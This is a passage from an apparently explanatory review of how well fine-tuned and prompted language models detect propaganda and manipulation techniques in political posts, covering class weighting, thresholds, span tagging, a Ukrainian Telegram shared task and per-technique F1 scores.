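When slogans occur in only 2% of posts, a post needs very strong evidence to reach a score of 0.5. If the scores are accurate probabilities, its wording has to be 49 times as common in posts with slogans as in posts without them. For a technique that occurs in 40% of posts, the wording only has to be 1.5 times as common. A model can therefore be fairly good at ranking posts by how likely they are to contain a slogan and still never report one.

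Rare techniques also give the model few examples to learn from. If slogans appear in 2% of 3,000 training posts, only 60 posts contain one. Researchers can correct for scores that are too low by changing the loss function or the threshold, but neither change adds examples.

### Weighting the rare cases

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Persuasion*, changed the loss. They multiplied each term by a weight:

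loss = (1/N) Σ w<sub>i</sub> × BCE(y<sub>i</sub>, p<sub>i</sub>), with w<sub>i</sub> = βy<sub>i</sub> + (1 − β)(1 − y<sub>i</sub>).

Here BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above, N is the number of terms, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. True cases get the weight β and all others get 1 − β. If β is 0.9, a bad score on a true case adds nine times as much to the loss as an equally bad score on a post without the technique. For an ideal model, this has the same effect as keeping the loss unweighted and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. For real models the effects can differ, because weighting also changes what they learn.

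Another common approach gives each technique its own weight. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), a study of a similar labelling task, weights positive examples by the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. The weight would be 49 for a technique found in 2% of posts and 1.5 for one found in 40%. Very large weights make the scores misleading. Suppose 2% of posts contain a slogan, and a post's wording is twice as common in posts with slogans as in posts without them. The chance that the post contains a slogan is only about 4%, but a weight of 49 raises its score to 0.67. Rahman and Rahman capped their weights at ten, mainly to keep training stable.

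Focal loss instead reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a classifier for political interviews and similar discourse, multiplies the loss by (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)², where p<sub>t</sub> is the score the model gives the correct answer. An easy example with p<sub>t</sub> = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while the missed case of doubt in the table above, with p<sub>t</sub> = 0.12, keeps 77%. This stops thousands of obvious negatives from dominating training.

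To measure how much their weighting mattered, Meguellati and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet, an English-language model with 110 million parameters, on French news articles translated into English. They tested it on English news from SemEval-2023, then removed one component at a time.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.406 | 0.218 |
| Punctuation removed | 0.397 | 0.197 |
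| Less suitable number of training passes | 0.385 | 0.164 |
| No weighting | 0.339 | 0.127 |
| No translated training data | 0.284 | 0.034 |

Without the weighting, macro-F1 fell by 42% and micro-F1 by only 16%, as expected if the model had mostly stopped predicting rare techniques. However, the comparison probably overstates how much the weighting helps, because lowering the threshold from its default of 0.5 might have recovered part of the loss without any weighting.

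Another result in the same study suggests that a micro-F1 of 0.34 means very little on this test. When Meguellati and colleagues trained two larger models, RoBERTa-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large, on the French data, both scored exactly 0.3418 on micro-F1 and 0.0401 on macro-F1. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely unless they both give the same few frequent labels to every paragraph. If so, giving every paragraph the same labels does as well on micro-F1 as XLNet without weighting. The full model's higher macro-F1, 0.218 against 0.040, is much better evidence that it learned something.

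In the last row of the table, removing the translation step presumably meant training an English-language model on French text. The result shows that the training text has to be in a language the model knows, but not that translated articles are better than articles originally written in English.

### Setting the threshold

Changing the threshold takes much less computation than changing the loss, since it requires no new training. Hromadka and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.29, which raised micro-F1 from 0.451 to 0.487 and macro-F1 from 0.224 to 0.275. They chose the threshold on the same development data they used to measure the gain, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

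The best threshold depends on how the model was trained. Hromadka and colleagues also left two languages out of the training data, and the best threshold for those was 0.25, because the model gave lower scores in languages it had no labelled examples for. For the weighted model of Meguellati and colleagues, the best threshold on development data was 0.6, which makes sense because weighting true cases more heavily pushes scores up. A score of 0.4 can therefore be a fairly confident detection with one classifier but fall below the threshold for another.

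In theory, a separate threshold for each technique would work better than one for all of them. Hromadka and colleagues decided against separate thresholds because they expected overfitting, where the thresholds fit chance patterns in the development data and do worse on new texts. Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) reduced this risk in *Hidden Persuasion* by finding the best threshold for each technique on several parts of the data and using the median.

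### Marking spans

To mark spans, a classifier labels each token instead of the whole post. The output layer takes each token's final vector and usually chooses among three tags: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside a span and O for outside. In the first sentence of the example, "vultures" and "butchered" are separate but adjacent spans, so each gets a B and the other words get an O. If the labels only showed whether each token was in a span, the two would merge into one span, "vultures butchered".

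Since tokens can be pieces of words, a program has to join them back into whole words afterwards. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025), which uses the same kind of tags to find causes and effects, does this and averages the scores over each span.

Many of the errors are in where spans begin and end. Rahman and Rahman found that their model often started a span one token late, or merged two spans and included the neutral words between them. Their clean-up step, which joins spans that are close together, may have caused some of the mergers.

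Finding a span and naming its technique is much harder than finding the span alone. A single tag per token can't represent overlapping techniques, such as an insult inside a question that expresses doubt, and the classifier has very few tokens from which to learn rare techniques. *Fine-Tuned Transformers for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Loginova, 2025) reports micro-F1 scores of only 0.02 to 0.06 in early experiments with 25 techniques.

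Another design uses two models, one to find the spans and one to name the technique in each. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) traces this design to SemEval-2020, which set the two steps as separate tasks. The second model cannot label a span that the first one missed. When Loginova tried this design, precision improved but recall dropped drastically.

### How Team GA won the Telegram competition

In a 2025 competition on detecting manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram posts, teams had 3,822 labelled posts for training (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025, *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*). The competition had two tracks, one for classifying ten techniques and one for marking manipulative spans of any kind. Team GA, from a technical university in Kyiv, won both. *Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi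 and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's winning system.

| Change | Task and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with 27 instead of 9 billion parameters | Techniques, macro-F1 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Team GA's thresholds instead of an older method | Techniques, macro-F1 | 0.457 | 0.481 |
| Average of several models instead of one | Techniques, macro-F1 | 0.481 | 0.494 |
| Reading in both directions instead of left to right | Spans, character F1 | 0.611 | 0.640 |
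| Average of several models instead of one | Spans, character F1 | 0.640 | 0.641 |

For comparison, giving every label to every post would score about 0.21 on the technique task, and marking every character would score about 0.39 on the span task.

The team's base model was Gemma 2, an open-weight language model from Google with about 50 times as many parameters as XLM-RoBERTa-large. It did better than the other models they tried, including the much larger Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). Size evidently wasn't the main reason, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 did almost as well as the 27-billion-parameter one.

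Gemma 2 is a decoder, a model that generates text by predicting the next token. It processes text from left to right, so each token's vector can't draw on the tokens after it. This matters little when classifying a whole post, because the last token's vector can draw on the entire post. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that using the last token's output works best for models of this kind.

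Team GA then set a separate threshold for each technique, because rare techniques get low scores. They first found the value that gave the highest F1 on a validation set of 764 posts. But a technique like straw man occurs in under 4% of posts, so its value was based on fewer than 30 true cases and partly reflected chance. They therefore also found the value at which the classifier assigns the label exactly as often as the annotators did, and used the average of the two values as the threshold.

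This works well when new posts contain each technique about as often as the training posts, as they did in this competition. It could fail on posts by politicians who use a technique much more or much less often. Bazdyrev and colleagues compared their thresholds only with an older method, not with the default threshold of 0.5, so their results don't show how much they gained over the default.

The team split the labelled posts into five parts, or folds, trained models on different combinations of them, and averaged the models' scores to correct for accidents in the training sample. If one model's training posts happened to include several slogans with exclamation marks, that model may rely on exclamation marks too much, but the others probably don't. Averaging improved the detection of techniques but made almost no difference for spans, perhaps because every post contains hundreds of characters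 to learn from but only a few techniques.

Reading only from left to right is a serious handicap when labelling spans. The verb is loaded language in "butchered our hospitals" but not in "butchered three pigs", and a left-to-right model has to classify "butchered" before it reaches the object. Team GA removed this restriction from Gemma 2, so that each token's vector could also depend on later tokens. Because Gemma 2 had not been trained to use later tokens, the team trained it to fill in hidden words in Ukrainian and Russian news, much as Conneau and colleagues had trained XLM-RoBERTa. Team GA then fine-tuned Gemma 2 on the labelled spans.

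The converted model was also trained on more Ukrainian and Russian news, which may explain part of the improvement from 0.611 to 0.640. But there is other evidence that using context from both directions helps. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* reports that lifting the restriction to preceding text during fine-tuning improved Gemma's results on most tasks in a general English benchmark. In Team GA's tests, mDeBERTa, a far smaller encoder that uses context from both directions, scored 0.612 on spans, about the same as the unconverted 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

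The team tried detecting manipulative posts first and then looking for spans only in those, but this didn't help because errors in the first step carried over into the second. Training one model on techniques and spans together didn't help either, though Akhynko and colleagues got a small gain on spans from it, from 0.586 to 0.599. In *ProBel*, a study of Arabic and English texts, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) found that training on spans alone can make a model worse at judging whole sentences.

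### Does more data help?

Labelled posts are scarce, so many teams have tried to get more training data by translating, generating or automatically labelling texts, with mixed results.

Translation is useful mainly when the model requires it. Hromadka and colleagues got a micro-F1 of 0.451 from a multilingual model trained on the original articles, against 0.404 from an English model trained on English translations. Translation can easily change the exact wording that makes a phrase loaded. On the Telegram posts, Team GA scored 0.370 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on English translations, while Akhynko and colleagues scored 0.450 with a model of the same size trained on the original posts. Akhynko and colleagues also used a more elaborate training procedure, so translation may not explain the whole gap.

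Adding more translated text has had uneven effects. Meguellati and colleagues increased their text more than sevenfold by using translated articles from all the languages instead of only French. XLNet's scores changed only slightly, with micro-F1 falling from 0.406 to 0.397 and macro-F1 rising from 0.218 to 0.232, but RoBERTa-base's macro-F1 rose from 0.117 to 0.216.

Training on synthetic posts lowered one classifier's score in the Telegram competition. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Framing the Language*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and got a macro-F1 of 0.422 with the original posts. The score fell to 0.352 with paraphrases written by a language model and to 0.360 with newly generated posts. They suspect that the generated text lacked wartime slang, such as a mocking word for poorly trained Russian conscripts. The team didn't check the quality of the synthetic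 posts, so the labels may also have been wrong.

Real text with automatic labels worked better. Khandoga and colleagues used their first model to label 400,000 Ukrainian news items, then trained new models on them. After another round of relabelling, macro-F1 reached 0.451. Some of this gain may have come from better thresholds. Training the first model took up most of the labelled posts and left only a fifth for setting its thresholds, while all of them were available for setting the later models' thresholds.

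Adding human-labelled data doesn't always improve a classifier either. Loginova added 2,821 sentences from Russian news channels, labelled by four volunteers, to the training data for detecting whether a text contains any technique. F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.82 for XLM-RoBERTa-base, stayed the same for another model and fell by 0.02 or 0.03 for two more. The new sentences came from different sources and annotators than the original ones, so they may have trained the models on a slightly different task.

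Kmainasi and colleagues tested whether labels from a stronger language model could replace human ones. A model trained on GPT-5's answers did worse than the same kind of model trained directly on human labels. As in the HQP comparison, testing against human labels favours the model trained on them, but that is probably the right test for a classifier meant to reproduce annotators' judgments.

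## Can a large language model do it from written definitions?

Researchers with few labelled posts can skip fine-tuning and ask a general-purpose large language model to label posts from written definitions. In most published tests, these prompted models beat trivial rules but usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models on common techniques. They did relatively well on rare techniques. Most of the tests prompted small or older models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

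### From training to instructions

Prompting describes the task in the model's input and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's parameters. A typical prompt contains the name and definition of each technique, the post, and instructions for formatting the answer. The model continues this text with a list such as "name calling, loaded language, slogans", and a short program turns the list into labels. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no labelled examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a few.

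Sahitaj and colleagues prompted a model to suggest labels to annotators and to explain why each span was propaganda.

Prompting makes it easy to change the taxonomy, since adding a technique only means adding a definition. But a definition leaves out much of what a classifier learns from labelled posts, such as how strong a word had to be before the annotators marked it as loaded language.

A prompted model also doesn't usually produce a reliable score for each technique, so researchers can't adjust a threshold afterwards. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, told their models to answer yes only if their confidence was at least 0.99. They describe this as a nudge, because the model doesn't calculate that probability. With this instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) had a precision of 0.88 to 0.96 but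 a recall of only 0.48 to 0.74 in the yes-or-no task of the 2025 Slavic competition. Its F1 on the Russian texts was 0.73, below the 0.86 from answering yes every time.

### Twenty-five definitions at once

Jose and Greenstadt first listed all 25 definitions in a simple prompt and asked which techniques a paragraph contained. They then improved the prompt in three steps. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini (2024) on development data, averaged over Bulgarian, Polish, Russian and Slovene.

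| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 definitions, list the techniques | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Plus reasoning and the 0.99 instruction | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Plus two examples per technique | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Same, but in two passes | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Jose and Greenstadt suspect that 25 definitions are too many for the model to handle. A more specific explanation is that the simple prompt lets the model name a few obvious techniques and stop without considering the others. Their reasoning prompt prevents this by making the model write yes or no beside each technique and quote the words that justify each yes. This step brought the largest gain in micro-F1.

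The gain from examples is less certain. Jose and Greenstadt took the examples from the debates they also used as development data, which may have inflated the scores. On the competition's test data, adding examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt raised micro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.04 in three languages and lowered it by 0.02 in Polish.

In the last step, the model received the first 13 techniques in one prompt and the other 12 in a second. It found more true cases but also raised more false alarms, perhaps because each prompt leads the model to mark at least one or two techniques as present. The average macro-F1 rose by 0.05, but nearly all of the gain came from Slovene, and the other three languages gained 0.01 or less. Splitting the list therefore seems to matter much less than making the model check every technique.

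None of these prompts solved the problem of missing context. F1 was close to zero for straw man, whataboutism and red herring in every language.

### One question per technique

Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025), in *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, asked a model 25 separate yes-or-no questions about each text, one for each technique. Each question came with one definition and one example, and the model had to write an explanation before its verdict. They also tried asking about several techniques in one prompt, but the models often returned answers in the wrong format.

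When asked about one technique at a time, the models raised many false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini (2025) had a recall of 0.78 but a precision of 0.15, so about six out of seven of the labels it assigned were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.11. GPT-4.1 mini's F1 of about 0.25 was only slightly better than that of a rule that always answers yes, which would have scored no more than 0.20 if Llama did at least as well as chance. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that three earlier language models over-predicted most labels, especially rare ones, in another annotation task.

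Sawiński and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the definitions. Whenever its answer on a training text differed from the gold label, they had it explain what was wrong with the definition and propose a better one. This produced 1,038 proposals, half of them for repetition, slogans and name calling. The model merged the proposals into 25 new definitions, about three times as long as the originals.

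The new definitions raised micro-F1 and macro-F1 for GPT-4.1 mini and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (2025), but lowered both for Llama. For most techniques, the new definitions increased recall and reduced precision, even though the models were already flagging far too much. Sawiński and colleagues noticed that the rewriting had mostly widened the definitions.

Rewriting definitions this way is a kind of training, since it uses gold labels and stores what the model learns from them as text. It can therefore pick up the annotators' mistakes and habits, just as fine-tuning does. Anyone who has only definitions, without labelled texts, can't use it.

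### Why prompts help with rare techniques

In the Slavic competition, fine-tuned systems had the best micro-F1 in three of the five languages, by 0.003 to 0.05. But Jose and Greenstadt's prompted models beat the best fine-tuned system on macro-F1 in four of the five, by 0.02 to 0.11.

A fine-tuned model sees few examples of a rare technique and may never report it (see the previous section). A prompted model gets a definition of every technique and will report some of the rare ones, finding a few true cases but also raising false alarms. The following invented results for 1,000 paragraphs show how this affects the scores.

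| | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language, 300 true cases | 210 of 300 labels correct, F1 0.70 | 180 of 300 labels correct, F1 0.60 |
| Slogans, 10 true cases | no labels assigned, F1 0 | 5 of 30 labels correct, F1 0.25 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Sawiński and colleagues, because they compared the same model before and after fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on labelled texts, with more negative than positive examples to discourage false alarms. Precision rose from 0.15 to 0.38 but recall fell from 0.78 to 0.26, while micro-F1 rose and macro-F1 fell. Adding the rewritten definitions to the fine-tuned model's prompt restored some of the recall and gave their best overall results.

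### Zero-shot scores for six broad groups

The task remains hard with broader categories. Piskorski and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1 mini) which of the six groups of techniques occurred in each sentence of their Slavic corpus, without giving them examples. Micro-F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, and Gemma 3 did best or tied for best in every language. Based on the corpus counts, a rule that answers yes for every group in every sentence would score between about 0.15 and 0.25, depending on the language and on how often several groups occur in the same sentence.

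The researchers also asked the models a separate yes-or-no question about each group. In Bulgarian, the models got similar scores for manipulative wording (0.46 to 0.48) and attack on reputation (0.42 to 0.56), but these scores aren't equally good because the two groups differ in how common they are. Manipulative wording appeared in at most 18% of the Bulgarian test sentences, so always answering yes would score 0.30 or less. Attacks on reputation appeared in up to a third, so always answering yes could score as much as 0.50, and only Gemma 3, at 0.56, was clearly above 0.50. Scores for calls and distraction were low in all three languages, between 0.08 and 0.28.

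### Two-step prompts before and after fine-tuning

Stähelin and colleagues tested whether a model classifies tweets better if it names a specific technique before choosing a broad category. They tested this on their intent-based scheme and on the technique-based scheme with merged groups. Both schemes had six categories, including "no propaganda". For each scheme they had 500 English tweets about the war in Ukraine, half of them propaganda. Of each 500, they used 210 for fine-tuning, 90 for validation and 200 for testing.

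With the direct prompt, the model chose one of the six categories straight away. With the two-step prompt, it named the tweet's most prominent technique or intent and then the category, in a single answer. The table gives weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its frequency, with macro-F1 in brackets. Answering "no propaganda" every time would score 0.33 (0.11).

| Scheme and prompt | GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | Phi-4 14B (2024) | Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | Qwen3 14B (2025) |
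|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, direct, untuned | 0.38 (0.20) | 0.55 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.30) | 0.48 (0.33) |
| Intents, two-step, untuned | 0.23 (0.14) | 0.40 (0.28) | 0.46 (0.26) | 0.33 (0.19) |
| Intents, direct, fine-tuned | 0.48 (0.23) | 0.56 (0.38) | 0.63 (0.43) | 0.69 (0.54) |
| Intents, two-step, fine-tuned | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.55 (0.41) | 0.61 (0.42) | 0.61 (0.43) |
| Techniques, direct, untuned | 0.41 (0.27) | 0.44 (0.42) | 0.55 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.42) |
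| Techniques, two-step, untuned | 0.43 (0.28) | 0.20 (0.36) | 0.19 (0.36) | 0.37 (0.37) |
| Techniques, direct, fine-tuned | 0.57 (0.44) | 0.51 (0.49) | 0.61 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.45) |
| Techniques, two-step, fine-tuned | 0.62 (0.53) | 0.60 (0.55) | 0.66 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.56) |

Before fine-tuning, the two-step prompt lowered weighted F1 in seven of eight comparisons. In four of the eight, the model did no better than it would have by always answering "no propaganda". Once a model has named a technique, it is unlikely to then answer "no propaganda", so if it names a technique in a post that has none, it will probably get the category wrong too.

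Fine-tuning on only 210 tweets raised weighted F1 by 0.01 to 0.47 for every model and prompt. After fine-tuning, the two-step prompt worked better for all four models on the technique-based scheme. On the more ambiguous intent-based scheme, it helped only GPT-4.1 nano and slightly or clearly hurt the other three. These scores don't support well Stähelin and colleagues' conclusion that the two-step prompt is especially useful for the intent-based scheme. With 200 test tweets and a single split of the data, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

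### When "Nazi" looks like propaganda

Most errors in this experiment were confusions between propaganda and ordinary tweets. To study them, Stähelin and colleagues sorted the test tweets by correct and predicted category and counted the most frequent words in each group.

Words such as "Ukraine", "Russia" and "war" were common in the non-propaganda tweets, whether or not the models labelled them correctly. The wrongly labelled tweets also contained stronger words, such as "Nazi", "genocide", "terrorist" and "destroy", as well as insults and campaign hashtags. Before fine-tuning, all four models tended to treat a mention of the war together with "Nazi" as an attack or an emotional appeal, even in tweets reporting an event or criticising propaganda. An invented example is "Kyiv museum opens exhibition on the Nazi occupation", which uses the word "Nazi" without any propaganda technique.

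Fine-tuning greatly reduced these errors. The models mostly stopped flagging neutral war reporting as propaganda, and the remaining false alarms were mostly heated tweets, such as explicit accusations of genocide. People often disagree about how to classify those tweets too. Among the propaganda tweets, the fine-tuned models mainly confused similar categories, such as shifting blame and delegitimising the opponent.

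Word counts can't prove that a word caused an error, because tweets that mention Nazis also differ in other ways. A stronger test would replace "Nazi" with "German" in the museum example and check whether the label changes. Still, the pattern appeared in models from three companies. Such errors would be a serious problem in a study of political posts, because journalists and politicians often quote the language they are criticising.

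### Prompted models against trained ones

Early comparisons favoured fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023) tested versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on English news. The best, GPT-4, scored 0.58, according to *Unmasking Propaganda*, compared with 0.62 for the best fine-tuned system on the same corpus. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), by Jose and Greenstadt, found that no prompted model beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa system on six techniques.

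In *Unmasking Propaganda*, the gap had closed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) scoring 0.636 at naming the techniques in whole articles and a fine-tuned DeBERTa model scoring 0.632. A rule that always answers yes would score about 0.44, the reported recall figures imply, if the test covered all 90 test articles. But the researchers fine-tuned only DeBERTa's last layer and a small output layer. Hromadka and colleagues found that keeping most layers fixed lowers accuracy considerably, so a fully fine-tuned model might have outscored Gemini.

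The Gemini prompt included no definitions and only asked which of "the 14 propaganda techniques" were present. Asking GPT-4.1 (2025) for explanations as well gave a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.37, and lowered its F1 from 0.61 to 0.53. Jose and Greenstadt's reasoning prompt raised precision instead, perhaps because it also asked for a "no" beside each absent technique. Asking only why techniques are present encourages the model to find reasons for them.

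*Transformer-Based Detection of Propaganda Techniques in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares GPT-5.3 (2026) with fine-tuned classifiers on Lithuanian news. Rizgelienė, Zaranka and colleagues fine-tuned a Lithuanian model with 149 million parameters separately for each of nine techniques. They also prompted GPT-5.3 separately for each technique, giving it either a definition alone or a definition and ten labelled sentences.

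They report that the fine-tuned classifiers outperformed GPT-5.3 on every technique except comparisons to Hitler or Stalin. But this comparison uses each classifier's best result, often from a test limited to sentences already marked as propaganda, while GPT-5.3 apparently had to label all the sentences. When the classifiers also labeled all the sentences, they averaged 0.58, against 0.54 for GPT-5.3 without examples and 0.53 with them. On that test, GPT-5.3 outperformed the classifiers on four of the nine techniques without examples and on three with them.

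These averages overstate how well the models detect propaganda techniques, because Rizgelienė and colleagues average the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no". A rule that always answers "no" gets about 0.50 on a technique found in 2% of sentences. GPT-5.3's best score for flag waving was 0.54, which corresponds to an F1 for "yes" of only about 0.09. It scored 0.77 for comparisons to Hitler or Stalin, which corresponds to about 0.55. A definition seems to be enough when a technique has a marker as obvious as these names, although the same marker can mislead a model when it appears in plain reporting.

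Kmainasi and colleagues tested several recent models in August 2026, but only on detecting whether a text contained any propaganda technique. They report the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer for every text | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (2025), prompted | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), prompted | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026), prompted | 0.67 | 0.44 |
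| Qwen2.5 7B (2024), prompted | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than a small open model from 2024, although it is far more capable in general. This may be because the prompt doesn't specify how strictly the annotators applied the definitions. They found a technique in 28% of the English texts and 64% of the Arabic ones, and identical definitions can't convey that difference. Adding examples to Qwen2.5's prompt improved detection in Arabic but worsened it in English.

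In *Comparing Methods for Multi-Label Classification of Manipulation Techniques in Ukrainian Telegram Content*, Melnychuk (2025) got a macro-F1 of 0.43 from a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large. Mistral Nemo (2024), prompted with relevant texts retrieved by a search model, scored 0.31, while classifiers based on simple word frequencies scored 0.32 to 0.36. The always-yes rule scored 0.21. Gemma and Mistral models with light fine-tuning scored 0.28 to 0.33. These low scores don't reflect a general weakness of such models, since Team GA won the same competition with a fine-tuned Gemma 2.

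As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 on this task. These models may well follow long lists of definitions better and be less easily misled by single words. It is less clear that they would predict a particular team's labelling habits any better.

### Does a model's political leaning affect its labels?

A model could be stricter with one side's posts than with the other's, for example by labelling an insult as name calling only when it comes from the right. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with propaganda techniques.

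The closest evidence comes from *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three language models as annotators on six tasks. Some models avoided harmful labels and others used them too often. When labelling political stance, all three shifted strong judgments toward neutral ones. This bias does not necessarily favour one party. A model that softens its judgments of all posts equally would undercount loaded language without making either side look worse.

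Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, gave six small open models the role of a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. War tweets that contained a propaganda technique averaged 2.4 in the left-leaning role and 3.4 in the right-leaning one, while tweets without a technique averaged about 3.4 in both. The gap could reflect the tweets' positions rather than their rhetoric, and it was smaller for news. More importantly, endorsing a post is a different task from labelling it, since a model could reject a post's message and still label its techniques correctly.

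Antelmi and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues that found systematic bias in how models evaluate propaganda with anti-American sentiment. This is a reason to suspect that a post's political target can affect how a model labels it, at least in international politics.

A model could also treat two parties differently without having any political leaning. If one party's politicians mention genocide or Nazis more often, perhaps because they are discussing a war or a memorial, a model that flags posts for those words will wrongly flag more of that party's posts.

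Researchers could test a model for political bias directly by changing only the party or politician named in real posts. Suppose the model finds name calling in 40% of the posts when the target is a Democrat and in 30% of the same posts when the target is a Republican. If the edited posts still make sense, the name must have affected the labels. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, the researchers would also need human labels, ideally from annotators who can't see the names.

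## How accurate are classifiers on political posts, technique by technique?

The best classifiers on political posts have a macro-F1, the average F1 across techniques, of about 0.5. Scores for individual techniques range from nearly 0.8 for loaded language to between 0.2 and 0.3 for straw man, whataboutism and bandwagon. Much of this variation comes from differences in how often the techniques occur. There are almost no separate scores for name calling and slogans on posts.

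### The Telegram data

The best evidence comes from the 2025 competition on Ukrainian Telegram posts. Its 9,557 posts are from news and political blog channels, 5,292 in Ukrainian and 4,265 in Russian. Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data journalism outlet, compiled the list of ten techniques. According to Kyslyi and colleagues, the outlet started from earlier Ukrainian research on Russian propaganda, then held a focus group where journalists, editors and media analysts discussed which rhetorical patterns count as manipulation, which might be acceptable during active fighting, and which do the most damage.

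According to *Carousel of Emotions*, Texty's own article about the project, fourteen annotators, mainly experienced journalists and media professionals, labelled the posts, and five newsroom reviewers checked their work. They found at least one technique in 62% of the Ukrainian posts and 76% of the Russian ones. Neither publication reports how often the annotators agreed, so it is unclear what score a careful human would get on this data.

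Loaded language, whataboutism and straw man mean roughly the same here as in the taxonomies for news. Other labels are specific to this list. Glittering generalities are appeals to abstract ideals, such as freedom or justice, in place of information or arguments. Euphoria means using good news to lift morale. Texty divides FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) into doubts about the Ukrainian government, the armed forces, reliable news sources, foreign partners and other things. A classifier can therefore partly predict a FUD label from the topic alone.

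### What a macro-F1 of 0.494 means

Twenty-two teams submitted systems, and Team GA's fine-tuned Gemma 2 won the technique track with a macro-F1 of 0.494.

For comparison, a classifier that answers yes for every post would get an F1 score of 2p/(1+p), where p is the share of posts that contain the technique. Loaded language occurs in 4,932 of the 9,557 posts, so p is 0.516 and the score is 0.68. Straw man occurs in 345 posts, which gives 0.07. The other eight techniques fall between 0.08 and 0.24, and the average over all ten is 0.21.

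Team GA's F1 of 0.494 was more than double that score of 0.21, so its classifier learned something about the techniques, but it covered only a little over a third of the distance from 0.21 to a perfect 1. If its precision and recall were equal, about half its labels were wrong and it missed about half the true cases. The third-placed system, by Rahman and Rahman, had an average precision of 0.39 and an average recall of 0.57, so for a typical technique about six in ten of its labels were wrong.

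Small differences between teams' scores mean little, since Team GA's own score was 0.474 on the 1,911 posts behind the public leaderboard and 0.494 on the 3,824 posts that decided the final ranking. The organisers split the posts at random, which probably makes every score higher than it would be on posts from new channels.

In the span track, Team GA's F1 was 0.641, compared with about 0.39 for marking the whole text as manipulative. The organisers call this measure token-level F1, though it effectively counts characters. Rahman and Rahman, who came second with 0.605, found about 65% of the manipulative text, but 44% of what they marked wasn't manipulative.

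Detecting manipulation is easier than identifying the technique used. Texty fine-tuned a model based on Llama 3.1 8B and reports that it separates manipulative from non-manipulative posts with 86% accuracy. Labelling every post manipulative would be right about 68% of the time. Texty also reports a precision of 91%, which means that 9% of the flagged posts weren't manipulative. Texty wrongly explains it as meaning that only 9% of non-manipulative posts were misclassified. If the test set had the same mix of posts as the full dataset, the reported accuracy and precision imply that the model wrongly flagged about 19% of non-manipulative posts, about twice the share Texty gives.

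### Scores for each technique

Akhynko and colleagues, who came second in the technique track, published an F1 score for each technique on all 5,735 test posts. The always-yes scores and the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Technique | Test posts | F1 | Always-yes score | Projected F1 at 4.1% frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,959 | 0.782 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Cherry picking | 768 | 0.467 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
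| Glittering generalities | 723 | 0.644 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Euphoria | 695 | 0.550 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 695 | 0.328 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| FUD | 576 | 0.525 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Appeal to fear | 449 | 0.450 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Bandwagon | 236 | 0.215 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Whataboutism | 235 | 0.296 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
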